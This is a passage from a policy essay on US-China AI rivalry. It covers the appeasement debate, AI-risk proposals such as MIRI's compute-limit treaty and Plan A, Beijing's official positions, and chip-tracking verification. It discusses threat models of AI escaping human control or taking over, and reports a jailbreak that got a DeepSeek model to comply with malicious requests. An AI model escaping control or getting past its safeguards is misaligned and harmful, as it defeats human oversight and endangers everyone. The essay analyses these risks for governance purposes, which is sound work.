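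One prediction in the appeasement objection is that Beijing will not return favours. It has returned some, but fewer than Washington hoped. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, reports that China signalled it would buy 200 Boeing aircraft when Americans expected 500, and that American officials say it is only partly keeping its promises on rare earths. China has done more about fentanyl.

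The evidence for the second prediction, that concessions will lead to larger demands, is thin. After the H200 offer, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations warned that Beijing might reject the chip and ask for the better Blackwell. Beijing instead held back even the H200. A Reagan Foundation essay that criticizes the truce concedes that the May 2026 summit did no harm to the regional military balance and no lasting damage to American alliances.

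One comparison supports the hawks' case, since it suggests that pressure may have made Xi more attentive. At the May summit, which followed the H200 offer, Xi hardly changed his expression while Trump praised him, by Hass's account. In November, days after Washington tightened the chip rules, Xi broke decades of precedent by meeting Trump at the airport, and called his efforts to steady relations "one for the history books" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). But Xi gives up little by being warm, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures at the same time.

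A government that is biding its time will keep promises that require no sacrifice, so only restraint that does require sacrifice would be strong evidence against the objection. For example, Beijing could report an AI accident that Washington had not discovered, or accept a military limit that its own generals disliked and that Americans could check. The objection would gain support if licensed chips turned up in Chinese weapons programmes, or if Beijing answered a concession by stepping up its exercises around Taiwan when Washington had done nothing new to provoke it.

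The trade truce comes up for extension by 10 January 2027. If Beijing retaliates only in response to the November chip rule, that would fit the spiral model. If it uses its control over minerals to demand something unrelated, such as an end to arms sales to Taiwan, Gallagher and Pottinger will have better evidence for their view than they had in 2024.

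## How people worried about AI catastrophe have answered

The dispute over appeasement is about what China wants. People who fear an AI catastrophe tend to think China's aims matter less than usual, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. Their central worry is alignment, the unsolved problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If a system far more capable than humans pursued other goals, it might permanently take control from humans or kill them.

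People worried about AI catastrophe draw very different conclusions about China. Some want democracies to build a long lead and use it to work on safety, while others think trying to get ahead is the main danger. A third group wants the United States and China to stop together and inspect each other.

### A lead that buys time

Amodei has worried about AI races for years and also wants tighter chip controls. He told ChinaTalk that the two positions "aren't really opposed". If the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, he said, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and nothing would stop them. Anthropic adds that with Chinese labs close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

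Anthropic also doubts that Chinese labs would be as careful. It says that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these figures are about misuse, and are weak evidence of which country's labs are more likely to lose control of an AI system. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so its safety argument serves its commercial interest.

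Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country could "cash in" some of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to do extra alignment work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this passage to attack it.

The plan works only if alignment takes less time than the lead provides. A country three months ahead can stop for about three months before its rival catches up, and Anthropic's target would allow one to two years. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that solving alignment would probably take more than a year and that he was not sure even a decade would be enough. He also said that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, in which case an American pause would slow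 China too and give the US more time than the lead suggests.

The leader also has to choose to slow down. An American company that paused would probably be overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one caught up, so Washington would have to make all of them pause. Amodei has proposed requiring outside tests for dangers including loss of control, and giving the government power to block a model's release. But that would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Kokotajlo's wish list includes a rule that would prevent this by requiring companies to devote, for example, 80 per cent of their compute to customers and 20 per cent to research.

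Amodei rejects chip sales, writing in January 2026 that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Quartz. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea at Davos that month. He can't accept separate spheres either, because he hopes the whole world will eventually join the democratic coalition. But he supports guardrails and safety talks, and has said that governments may need much more aggressive rules if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials. This last position suggests that his disagreement with supporters of a halt is partly about timing.

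Some of the sharpest criticism of Amodei has circulated among people who share his fears. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them gather, calls his argument strange. It notes that he concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence.

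### AI-risk circles and the chip controls of 2022

Some restrainers distrust everyone who warns of AI catastrophe, partly because of who worked on the first chip controls. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and the White House science office. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tarun Chhabra, who later helped lead the American side at the Geneva talks, and Ben Buchanan both became technology advisers in the White House.

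The same foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded much of the surrounding network. It concentrates on global catastrophic risks and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its main funder. The personal ties have lasted. Amodei credited the entente strategy to a RAND draft in 2024, and in June 2026 he thanked Matheny for comments on his essay about AI policy.

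This history helps explain Triolo's complaint that American officials turned compute governance against China. When people from the same circles now propose international limits on compute, a restrainer or a Chinese official may reasonably wonder whether the limits would also bind America.

But the careers do not prove that fear of runaway AI produced the controls. Transformer itself says that the belief in imminent, decisive AI spread through Washington after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls began. In 2021 an official commission led by Eric Schmidt had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, citing China's plans and progress. McGuire also denies that his colleagues relied on the idea of an intelligence explosion. People worried about AI risk clearly had influence, but the ordinary military and economic case for the controls might have been enough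 on its own.

### Racing as the danger

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark objects to the entente strategy because nobody knows how to control the AI that the winner would build, so the winner would lose too. Rendall and his co-authors accept this and add two older dangers, that the United States might be overtaken and that the race might start a war.

They expect racing to make loss of control more likely because building an unsafe system is faster and easier than building a safe one. A race shortens the time available for alignment and draws money and researchers away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research with China harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar argument in an earlier paper, *Against Racing to AGI*.

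When there are several developers, the least cautious one can also decide the outcome for everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that six companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic system to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If five of the companies are American and one is Chinese, shutting the Chinese company out of the race lowers the chance only to about 41 per cent. An American lead may therefore do little for safety while American companies go on racing one another.

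Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American lead would work as Aschenbrenner hoped. That would require China to stand by while the United States built superintelligence, and then either give in to intimidation or lose a war without inflicting more harm than Americans could accept. They also see little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment, as it would need to. They add that an American monopoly might even help someone become a dictator in the United States.

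Their other main claim is that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies the politics of AI risk, as saying that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Transformer supports this claim with China's own documents. The government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, the latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it, and Beijing has not pooled the country's compute in one national effort. This is fairly good evidence about official policy so far, but weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if it believed Washington was about to gain a decisive lead.

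Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. It may already be weakening the people in China whom safety advocates most want to help. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

On this point, opponents of racing nearly agree with the restrainers, and Rendall and his co-authors cite Triolo repeatedly. They do not adopt his position on chips, however. They mention the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently, but they do not recommend more sales.

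They are also wary of a worldwide halt, because states may not accept the monitoring and because better algorithms should eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The two countries could do the research together, or the United States could give its results away, as it shared the design of locks for nuclear weapons with Moscow.

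Sharing safety methods would help a developer that doesn't know how to make its system safe more than one that knows how but won't accept the delay. Kokotajlo expects alignment to carry a "safety tax" in extra money, compute or time, much as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. In a race, a company might read the free instructions and skip the steps that require these extra resources.

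### A halt that both countries could check

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's executive council.

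The draft limits the total number of calculations a developer may use to train a model.

- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used about four times this amount.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train freely.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models and build specialised ones, such as software for self-driving cars.

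The coalition would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make its limit on training runs largely ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued for four years, a legal training run would achieve what takes 81 times as much computing today.

They admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement, but they accept this because they think a pause by one country would achieve too little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Their agreement therefore has to cover the whole world. It would deny chips and chipmaking machines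 to countries that don't join, and members could go beyond sanctions to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a less severe plan. *AI 2040* is a scenario describing "Plan A", which is what the group thinks governments should do. It calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). The two countries would let AI improve under a shared ceiling, raise the ceiling together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies would publish their research methods so that others could catch up. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could resume the race with far more compute.

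Plan A combines rough parity with an enforcement system, and it has to cover much more than AI labs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, considers what happens if advanced AI lets the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and China's by only 100 per cent. If the two economies started at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years, and the United States could crush China without breaking any rule about AI. Plan A therefore caps growth at one doubling a year. None of the restrainers' versions of parity includes anything like this cap.

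Alexander thinks Beijing might agree because it is losing, so an "enforced tie" would be a gain. It is harder to see why Washington would. Count winning the race as 1, losing as 0, a tie as one half, and a catastrophe as −*D*. If *w* is a country's chance of winning as long as there is no catastrophe, and *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, then racing is worth

(1 − *c*)*w* − *cD*.

Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent. If it sees no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8, and it will refuse a tie. If it puts the risk at 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.72 − 0.1*D*, where *D* is how bad human extinction is relative to how good winning is. It should then prefer the tie if *D* is greater than 2.2.

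This assumes that the deal removes the risk, but Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even under Plan A, though he thinks every alternative is worse. So an American government would have to believe both that the danger is serious and that the deal would reduce it substantially. His team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

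China's interest in a deal could also weaken. In a reply to one critic, someone who appears to be an author of the plan concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, although the United States would have more. Gan's test of Plan A found that similar rivals were harder to hold to an agreement, which suggests a further problem because the plan is designed to make the two countries similar. The critic's own essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan is only "half of a deal" because it details how to make compute visible to governments but contains no procedure for making decisions. If Washington thought it was safe to raise the ceiling and Beijing did not, nobody would know whose view prevailed.

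Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This is closer than a treaty to what restrainers usually recommend, because America would hold back before knowing whether China would follow.

### How the five proposals fare

| Proposal | Supporters of a lead | Opponents of racing | Supporters of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | Limits on particular dangers, but no promise to stop slowing Chinese AI | Useful if it calms the race | Too weak, since both countries would keep building |
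| Guardrails | Yes, preferably from far ahead | Yes, starting with safety research | Yes, as a first step |
| Rough parity | No | Only if neither country is racing | Only under inspection |
| Separate spheres | No | No clear position | No, because the rules must apply everywhere |
| Looser chip controls | No | No clear position | MIRI would deny chips to countries outside the deal |

Several of these answers are inferences, since few people in this camp have discussed all five proposals. Guardrails are the only proposal that all three groups support. Supporters of an American lead firmly oppose chip sales, but opposition is less uniform in the other groups. One summary of Kokotajlo's policy list includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", which leaves his preference unclear. MIRI's objection also differs from Amodei's, because MIRI would have much less reason to keep chips from China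 if China joined the agreement and let inspectors in.

Nearly everyone worried about AI catastrophe rejects parity between two countries that are still racing. Amodei thinks parity is worse than an American lead. MIRI thinks a lead doesn't solve the problem either, because the leader is still building something it can't control.

### Fear of war and fear of the machine

Restrainers fear that the United States will start a war or exhaust itself by trying to dominate, while people worried about AI catastrophe fear the technology itself, even in a peaceful world. If Washington and Beijing settled their quarrels while companies in both countries kept building more capable systems, a restrainer could call this a success. MIRI would expect it to end in extinction, and would care little which country built the system responsible.

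This also explains why they disagree about regulation. Lonergan and Jensen recommend permissive rules at home, whereas even Amodei wants a regulator that can ground a model as aviation authorities ground an unsafe aircraft. Restrainers would find a global halt even harder to accept, because MIRI's agreement would commit the United States to finding and stopping dangerous AI projects anywhere, indefinitely, and they have spent decades arguing against such commitments.

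Restrainers and supporters of a halt can work together on guardrails and on opposing a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Their alliance would be strained if China offered peace and trade but refused inspections. Most restrainers would probably accept the offer, while supporters of a halt would think it failed to address the main danger.

### The summits of 2026

Supporters of a halt want to stop the training of more capable models, but none of the three Trump–Xi summits limited such training. Even Bessent's broadest account of the Shenzhen understanding covers only military use of AI.

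Before the Beijing summit, Transformer had treated reports of official AI talks under Bessent as a tentative sign that the race story was losing influence. It also quoted him saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Anthropic's paper came out the same month as the Beijing summit and doesn't mention it, but its claim that safety talks go best from a position of strength is almost the same as Bessent's explanation of why China was willing to talk. In September, the month of the Washington summit, Amodei appealed to the UN Security Council for small agreements. In October, Rendall and his co-authors still thought that only Washington was promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

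In July, Kokotajlo described serious cooperation as hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact about AI. His model was the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when they planned the war together while spying on each other. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is far smaller, but it could serve as a beginning, since MIRI's timetable starts with confidence-building and transparency and adds hard limits later. Neither government has shown any interest in those limits, and by early December they do not appear to have held even the first exchange they promised.

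## How Beijing has received these offers

For years Chinese officials rejected the terms "competition" and "guardrails", which American advocates of a calmer rivalry usually consider moderate. The officials' reasons matter because nearly all the alternatives to AI primacy need Beijing's cooperation.

### Why "competition" and "guardrails" sounded hostile

Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, set out the objection at a press conference in March 2023, recorded in Peking University's *秦刚外长记者会全文在这里* (2023), a bilingual transcript. A month earlier an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, and the first chip controls were five months old. The Biden administration was saying that it wanted to "out-compete" China without fighting it. Qin replied that what Washington called competition was an attempt to contain and suppress China in every field. He compared it to an Olympic race in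 which one runner keeps trying to trip or injure the other. (In the Chinese version the runner wants his opponent to end up in the Paralympics, a detail missing from the English.)

He was just as blunt about guardrails. He took the American idea to mean that China should not respond to attacks or insults. If Washington kept speeding down the wrong path, he said, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing".

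Qin had a point that a set of rules can restrict China's responses to American pressure while allowing the pressure itself. Rudd's framework, for instance, permits chip controls but restricts cyberattacks and exercises around Taiwan, which are some of China's best ways to respond. A Chinese official could see such rules as a ban on retaliation. Rudd could reply that he also asked Washington to end high-level visits to Taipei. The complaint also doesn't apply to every guardrail. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which Xi endorsed in Lima 20 months after Qin spoke, doesn't limit how China can respond to a chip ban.

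Beijing's formula, which Qin credited to Xi, is mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang said each country must respect the other's social system and development path, its core interests and major concerns, and its right to development. Both must also abide by three joint communiqués, issued between 1972 and 1982, that deal largely with Taiwan. Rudd starts with rules of conduct and lets the two governments go on disagreeing about their aims, whereas Beijing wants Washington to accept some of China's aims as the basis for everything else.

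### From "competition" to "strategic stability"

Wang gave that briefing the day after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and parts of it were softer than Qin's answer three years earlier.

| | Qin Gang, March 2023 | Wang Yi, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A name for containment | "Nothing new", but it should not define the relationship |
| Limits | Guardrails would stop China from answering back | Competition should stay "within proper limits" |
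| Who has to change | The United States | Both governments, which should keep their policies steady and honour their words |
| Taiwan | The first red line | The most important issue, on which America should take "concrete actions" |

Beijing had conceded that great powers compete, and it now presented limits as something both countries needed. But Wang's idea of healthy competition, in which each country mainly tries to outdo itself, would rule out an export control meant to slow the other down.

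Trump also gave ground by accepting Beijing's framework, a move the Carnegie Endowment calls unexpected and significant. Beijing seems to have been keener than Washington on AI talks at that point. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

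The phrase "constructive strategic stability" commits China to little that anyone could check. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says it will guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term. He and Wang both insisted that it was not a slogan and required action, but neither named an action that China would take on Taiwan or military AI. The "proper limits" are undefined, so Beijing can say that chip controls exceed them and Washington can say the same of stealing model weights. The right to development probably matters most for AI, because Beijing can always cite it against any control on chips.

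"Strategic stability" comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means that neither side could gain by striking first. Beijing now applies the term to its whole relationship with Washington but still cares about the older meaning. Days after Trump left, Xi and Vladimir Putin condemned his planned Golden Dome missile defence system and called the United States "irresponsible" for letting the New START treaty lapse, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. This suggests that Beijing would welcome the American half of RAND's fourth principle, a promise not to undermine China's deterrent. It is less clear whether Beijing would accept limits on its own forces, since New START bound only Washington and Moscow.

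Chinese officials still use the word "competition" at home. On the day of Wang's briefing, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, posted *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* by Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy. The title refers to AI's "competitive landscape", and Yu presents faster AI development as a strategic question for China. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a government can think it is in a race and still dislike a rival's proposal to define the whole relationship that way. But Wang's wording is not evidence that China has stopped competing.

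### Human control and the *Qiushi* essay

Xi made his most detailed recent statement on AI risk in July 2026, in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published in English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. He added that the faster the technology moved, the sooner countries had to improve their safeguards against losing control of it.

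In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose both the overuse of national security as a justification in AI and any state that puts its own security above that of others. Beijing therefore sees American chip controls as part of the safety problem. China's clearest commitment in the speech is to regulate AI at home, which it can do by itself. The speech doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, so it offers little support for Bessent's claim that Xi accepted a military limit in Shenzhen four months later.

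"Human control" may also mean something narrower in Beijing than in Washington. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. That need gives Chinese leaders a strong motive to prevent runaway AI, since a system that escaped its developers' control would also escape the party's. It also gives them a motive to call a system controlled when it is only obedient to the party.

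On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi* published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. This passage resembles warnings from MIRI and Amodei. It follows more familiar dangers, including forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military command software that leaves less time to decide and could turn a misjudgement into a war.

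Qing's remedies are far milder than the diagnosis. Qing wants better tools for detecting risks, rules that leave each country free to regulate in its own way, and help for developing countries, but does not propose limits on training, inspections of data centres or a pause. Because the great powers can't agree on much for now, Qing recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" work on extreme weather, public health, disaster relief and everyday services. Qing also calls for a long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons.

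This order is defensible, since two governments that can't cooperate on flood warnings are unlikely to inspect each other's data centres. But Qing, unlike MIRI, never specifies the hard limits that would come afterwards. Confidence built by cooperating on weather forecasts may also not extend to weapons, where each side has much more to hide.

Qing also blames "individual countries" for imposing round after round of unilateral export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN, and writes that the resulting mistrust has blocked work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay appeared online on the same day as Washington's rule on overseas data centres, though the journal must have prepared it earlier. A shorter version on the *Qiushi* website, dated 27 November, keeps the warning about human survival but omits the complaint about export controls. The omission probably means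 nothing, because the shorter version reproduces the first part of the essay, though it could be a small courtesy after the summit.

It is unclear how far the essay speaks for the leadership. It is a signed article in an authoritative journal, and parts of it repeat Xi's July speech almost word for word, but the line about human survival is not in that speech. Only weeks earlier, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing had dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese leader may believe both that superintelligence is dangerous and that Americans who propose a slowdown would use it to stay ahead.

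Official media had already given space to someone willing to go slower. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noting that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. In the Chinese text, from People's Daily (2026), Zeng doubts that today's main alignment method, in which people rate a model's answers, would work on a superintelligence. He says one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everybody requires cooperation and an international body with real enforcement powers. He would accept a slightly slower pace in return for firmer safety. That is closer to what supporters of a halt want than anything in the official texts, which have repeated his alarm more readily than his call for an enforcement body.

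### What China offers instead

Washington's proposals mostly concern the two great powers, while Beijing's are addressed to all other countries. Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Chinese officials present most of what came later as carrying it out. Chen Zhimin (2026) explains the principles in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an article for People's Daily. Under these principles, every country, whatever its size, has an equal right to develop AI and help write the rules, nobody should impose one model of regulation or one set of values, and the UN should be the main forum.

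The World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to turn these principles into an institution. China and 28 other countries founded it in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. That makes it slightly larger than Pax Silica, the American-led coalition. Chen calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and says it is open to all states and will supplement the UN. Its planned work includes joint research, training, and aligning national strategies and technical standards, none of which would restrict what a Chinese AI company may build.

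Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, AI centres for six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is small, at seven or eight places per country per year if spread evenly over about 130 developing countries.

Open-weight models are a much larger contribution. Xinhua's *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (2026) presents DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as public goods that let poorer countries use AI cheaply. It also reports that since February, weekly use of Chinese models has exceeded that of American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. This probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to the cheapest model and many large companies buy directly from American developers. It is still good evidence that Chinese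 models attract customers who have a choice.

Beijing's safety and development arguments conflict here. Qing blames criminals using open-source tools for some of the year's forgeries, and writes that a single flaw in a widely used open model damaged companies in dozens of countries. The warning about human survival is also a reason to worry about publishing the weights of ever stronger models, but Qing doesn't propose stopping. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access, which could protect a commercial advantage as easily as prevent an accident.

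For many governments, the offer still has an advantage over the American proposals. It gives them a seat in an organisation and some free software, whereas managed competition gives them mainly the hope that the United States and China won't fight. But an organisation without the United States can't restrain the companies that build the most capable models.

### Chinese scholars on American restraint

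Chinese scholars disagree about how long American restraint will last. An article on Fudan University's American studies site describes the truce that followed the leaders' October 2025 meeting in Busan as a short and fragile "tactical stability", and presents the May 2026 summit as the start of a steadier stage. Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, is more sceptical. In remarks published by the university's AI governance centre, she says that the last three American administrations have differed in emphasis but shared the premise that China is their most important strategic competitor in AI.

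It follows fairly naturally from Cai's premise that American restraint is a pause before renewed containment, though she does not say so herself. If presidents of both parties want the same thing, a friendly year under one of them is little guide to the next. The chip rule that came days before the Shenzhen summit will have strengthened this suspicion, which mirrors the American one that China is using the truce to build strength.

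She also warns that more pressure on Chinese models would backfire. She says Chinese developers are for now chasing closed American models, and concedes that they are still behind. More pressure would turn this chase into a contest built around open-source models worldwide, the outcome she thinks Washington fears most.

Other scholars look for shared interests. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019. In the center's June 2026 collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, Xiao Qian argues that AI safety belongs in a relationship dominated by tariffs and chips. An earlier Tsinghua collection, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (March 2026), deals with terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Two months later, Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from such groups, so at least on this subject, the two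 countries' experts and officials were working on the same problem.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University object to how both sides frame the problem. They argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons hides basic differences in how the two technologies work and spread, and that comparing today's rivalry to the Cold War leaves out every other country and company that matters. Their criticism applies to MAIM and, to some extent, to MIRI's treaty. It also happens to suit Beijing, which prefers a forum with many members to an arms-control negotiation in which Washington could demand inspections.

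In *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (2026), Feng Shuai, of a Shanghai institute for international studies, worries more about the armed forces. Feng writes that militaries have already put large language models into operational command systems. If so, a promise to keep humans involved will have to cover the software that advises them.

### What each proposal would need from Beijing

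Managed competition requires Beijing to accept hard American competition, and Chinese officials have moved somewhat closer to that by no longer rejecting the word "competition" outright. They have hardly moved on Taiwan. Wang called unification the party's "unwavering, historic mission" and asked for concrete steps only from the American side. Beijing will probably keep agreeing to meetings, trade boards and general promises of restraint, while expecting Washington to earn any reduction in exercises around Taiwan.

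Guardrails require both sides to disclose problems and answer each other's calls. The *Qiushi* essay is surprisingly helpful on disclosure. Qing complains that countries have no common rules on which software flaws to report, how serious they must be and what details to reveal, and that this confusion has delayed repairs. An American negotiator could quote this passage in support of common rules for the incident channel. China's record on hotlines is worse. After the balloon incident in February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The promised memorandum on crisis communications would be more useful if it required each side to take such calls.

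Limits on military AI are less likely. Chinese writers recognise that automated command systems could escalate a conflict, and Beijing accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But a limit on drones or missile defences could restrict the Chinese military in a war over Taiwan, and Beijing has not confirmed even Bessent's loosest version of such a limit. A written statement about nuclear warning software might be achievable, because it would extend what both sides have already said.

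Beijing would like the status that rough parity brings. Parity would leave the American advantage in compute in place, and Beijing already lives with that gap. But because Beijing speaks of a right to development, it would find it hard to accept the gap formally while export controls help maintain it. Parity would also require a promise not to pull ahead in secret, and neither Xi's speech nor the *Qiushi* essay offers to limit how capable Chinese AI becomes.

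Separate spheres would require China to leave some markets alone and tolerate American alliances, and the official texts are least promising on these points. Qin condemned "camp-based confrontation", and Qing's attack on exclusive clubs plainly applies to Pax Silica. China's own plans set no geographic boundary, since the six regional groups that will get AI centres include the Arab League, to which Qatar belongs, and the main association of Latin American and Caribbean states. Wang's list of things to respect omits American alliances. But Beijing has coexisted with those alliances for decades, so it might tolerate an American AI sphere, even though it would never endorse one.

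Washington would find it hard to get something in return for looser chip controls. Chinese officials regard the controls as an injustice, so they would see lifting them as the correction of a wrong, for which China need not give anything in return. Beijing is also unenthusiastic about the chips. Washington would probably do better to negotiate China's AI commitment as a separate agreement and announce the chip licences alongside it, so that Chinese leaders wouldn't have to admit that they had made a concession to get them.

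## Whether AI safety needs the control of chips

Critics of the chip controls would give up some of the controls in exchange for calmer relations with China. But many proposals for limiting dangerous AI depend on chips, because chips are the only part of AI that outsiders can count. Easing the controls to calm the rivalry now could therefore make limits on AI harder to verify later. How serious this conflict is depends on what the controls are for.

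### Why chips are easier to count than the rest of AI

Chips are easier to track than algorithms or datasets, which a developer can copy in minutes and keep on a disk. Chips take up space, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow most new chips by watching a handful of sites.

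Chips that companies already own are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

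Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

If the limit on training is as low as the 10²⁴ calculations that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could break the agreement in a building small enough that satellites would probably miss it. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the limit in 29 days.

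### From a declaration to an audit

Nuclear inspections provide a model for compute governance. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors regularly check. A similar system for AI would work roughly like this:

1. Each government declares its AI chips, with their serial numbers, owners and locations.
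2. Inspectors compare the declaration with chipmakers' production and sales records, and follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.
3. Remote checks and visits confirm that the chips are still there.
4. Auditors check what the data centres are computing.
5. Intelligence agencies look for data centres that nobody declared.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known location sends a coded challenge to the chip, which answers using a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres from the server. A slow answer proves much less, because the owner can delay the traffic. The system would cost less than $1 million to develop and between $2.5 million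 and $12.5 million a year to run.

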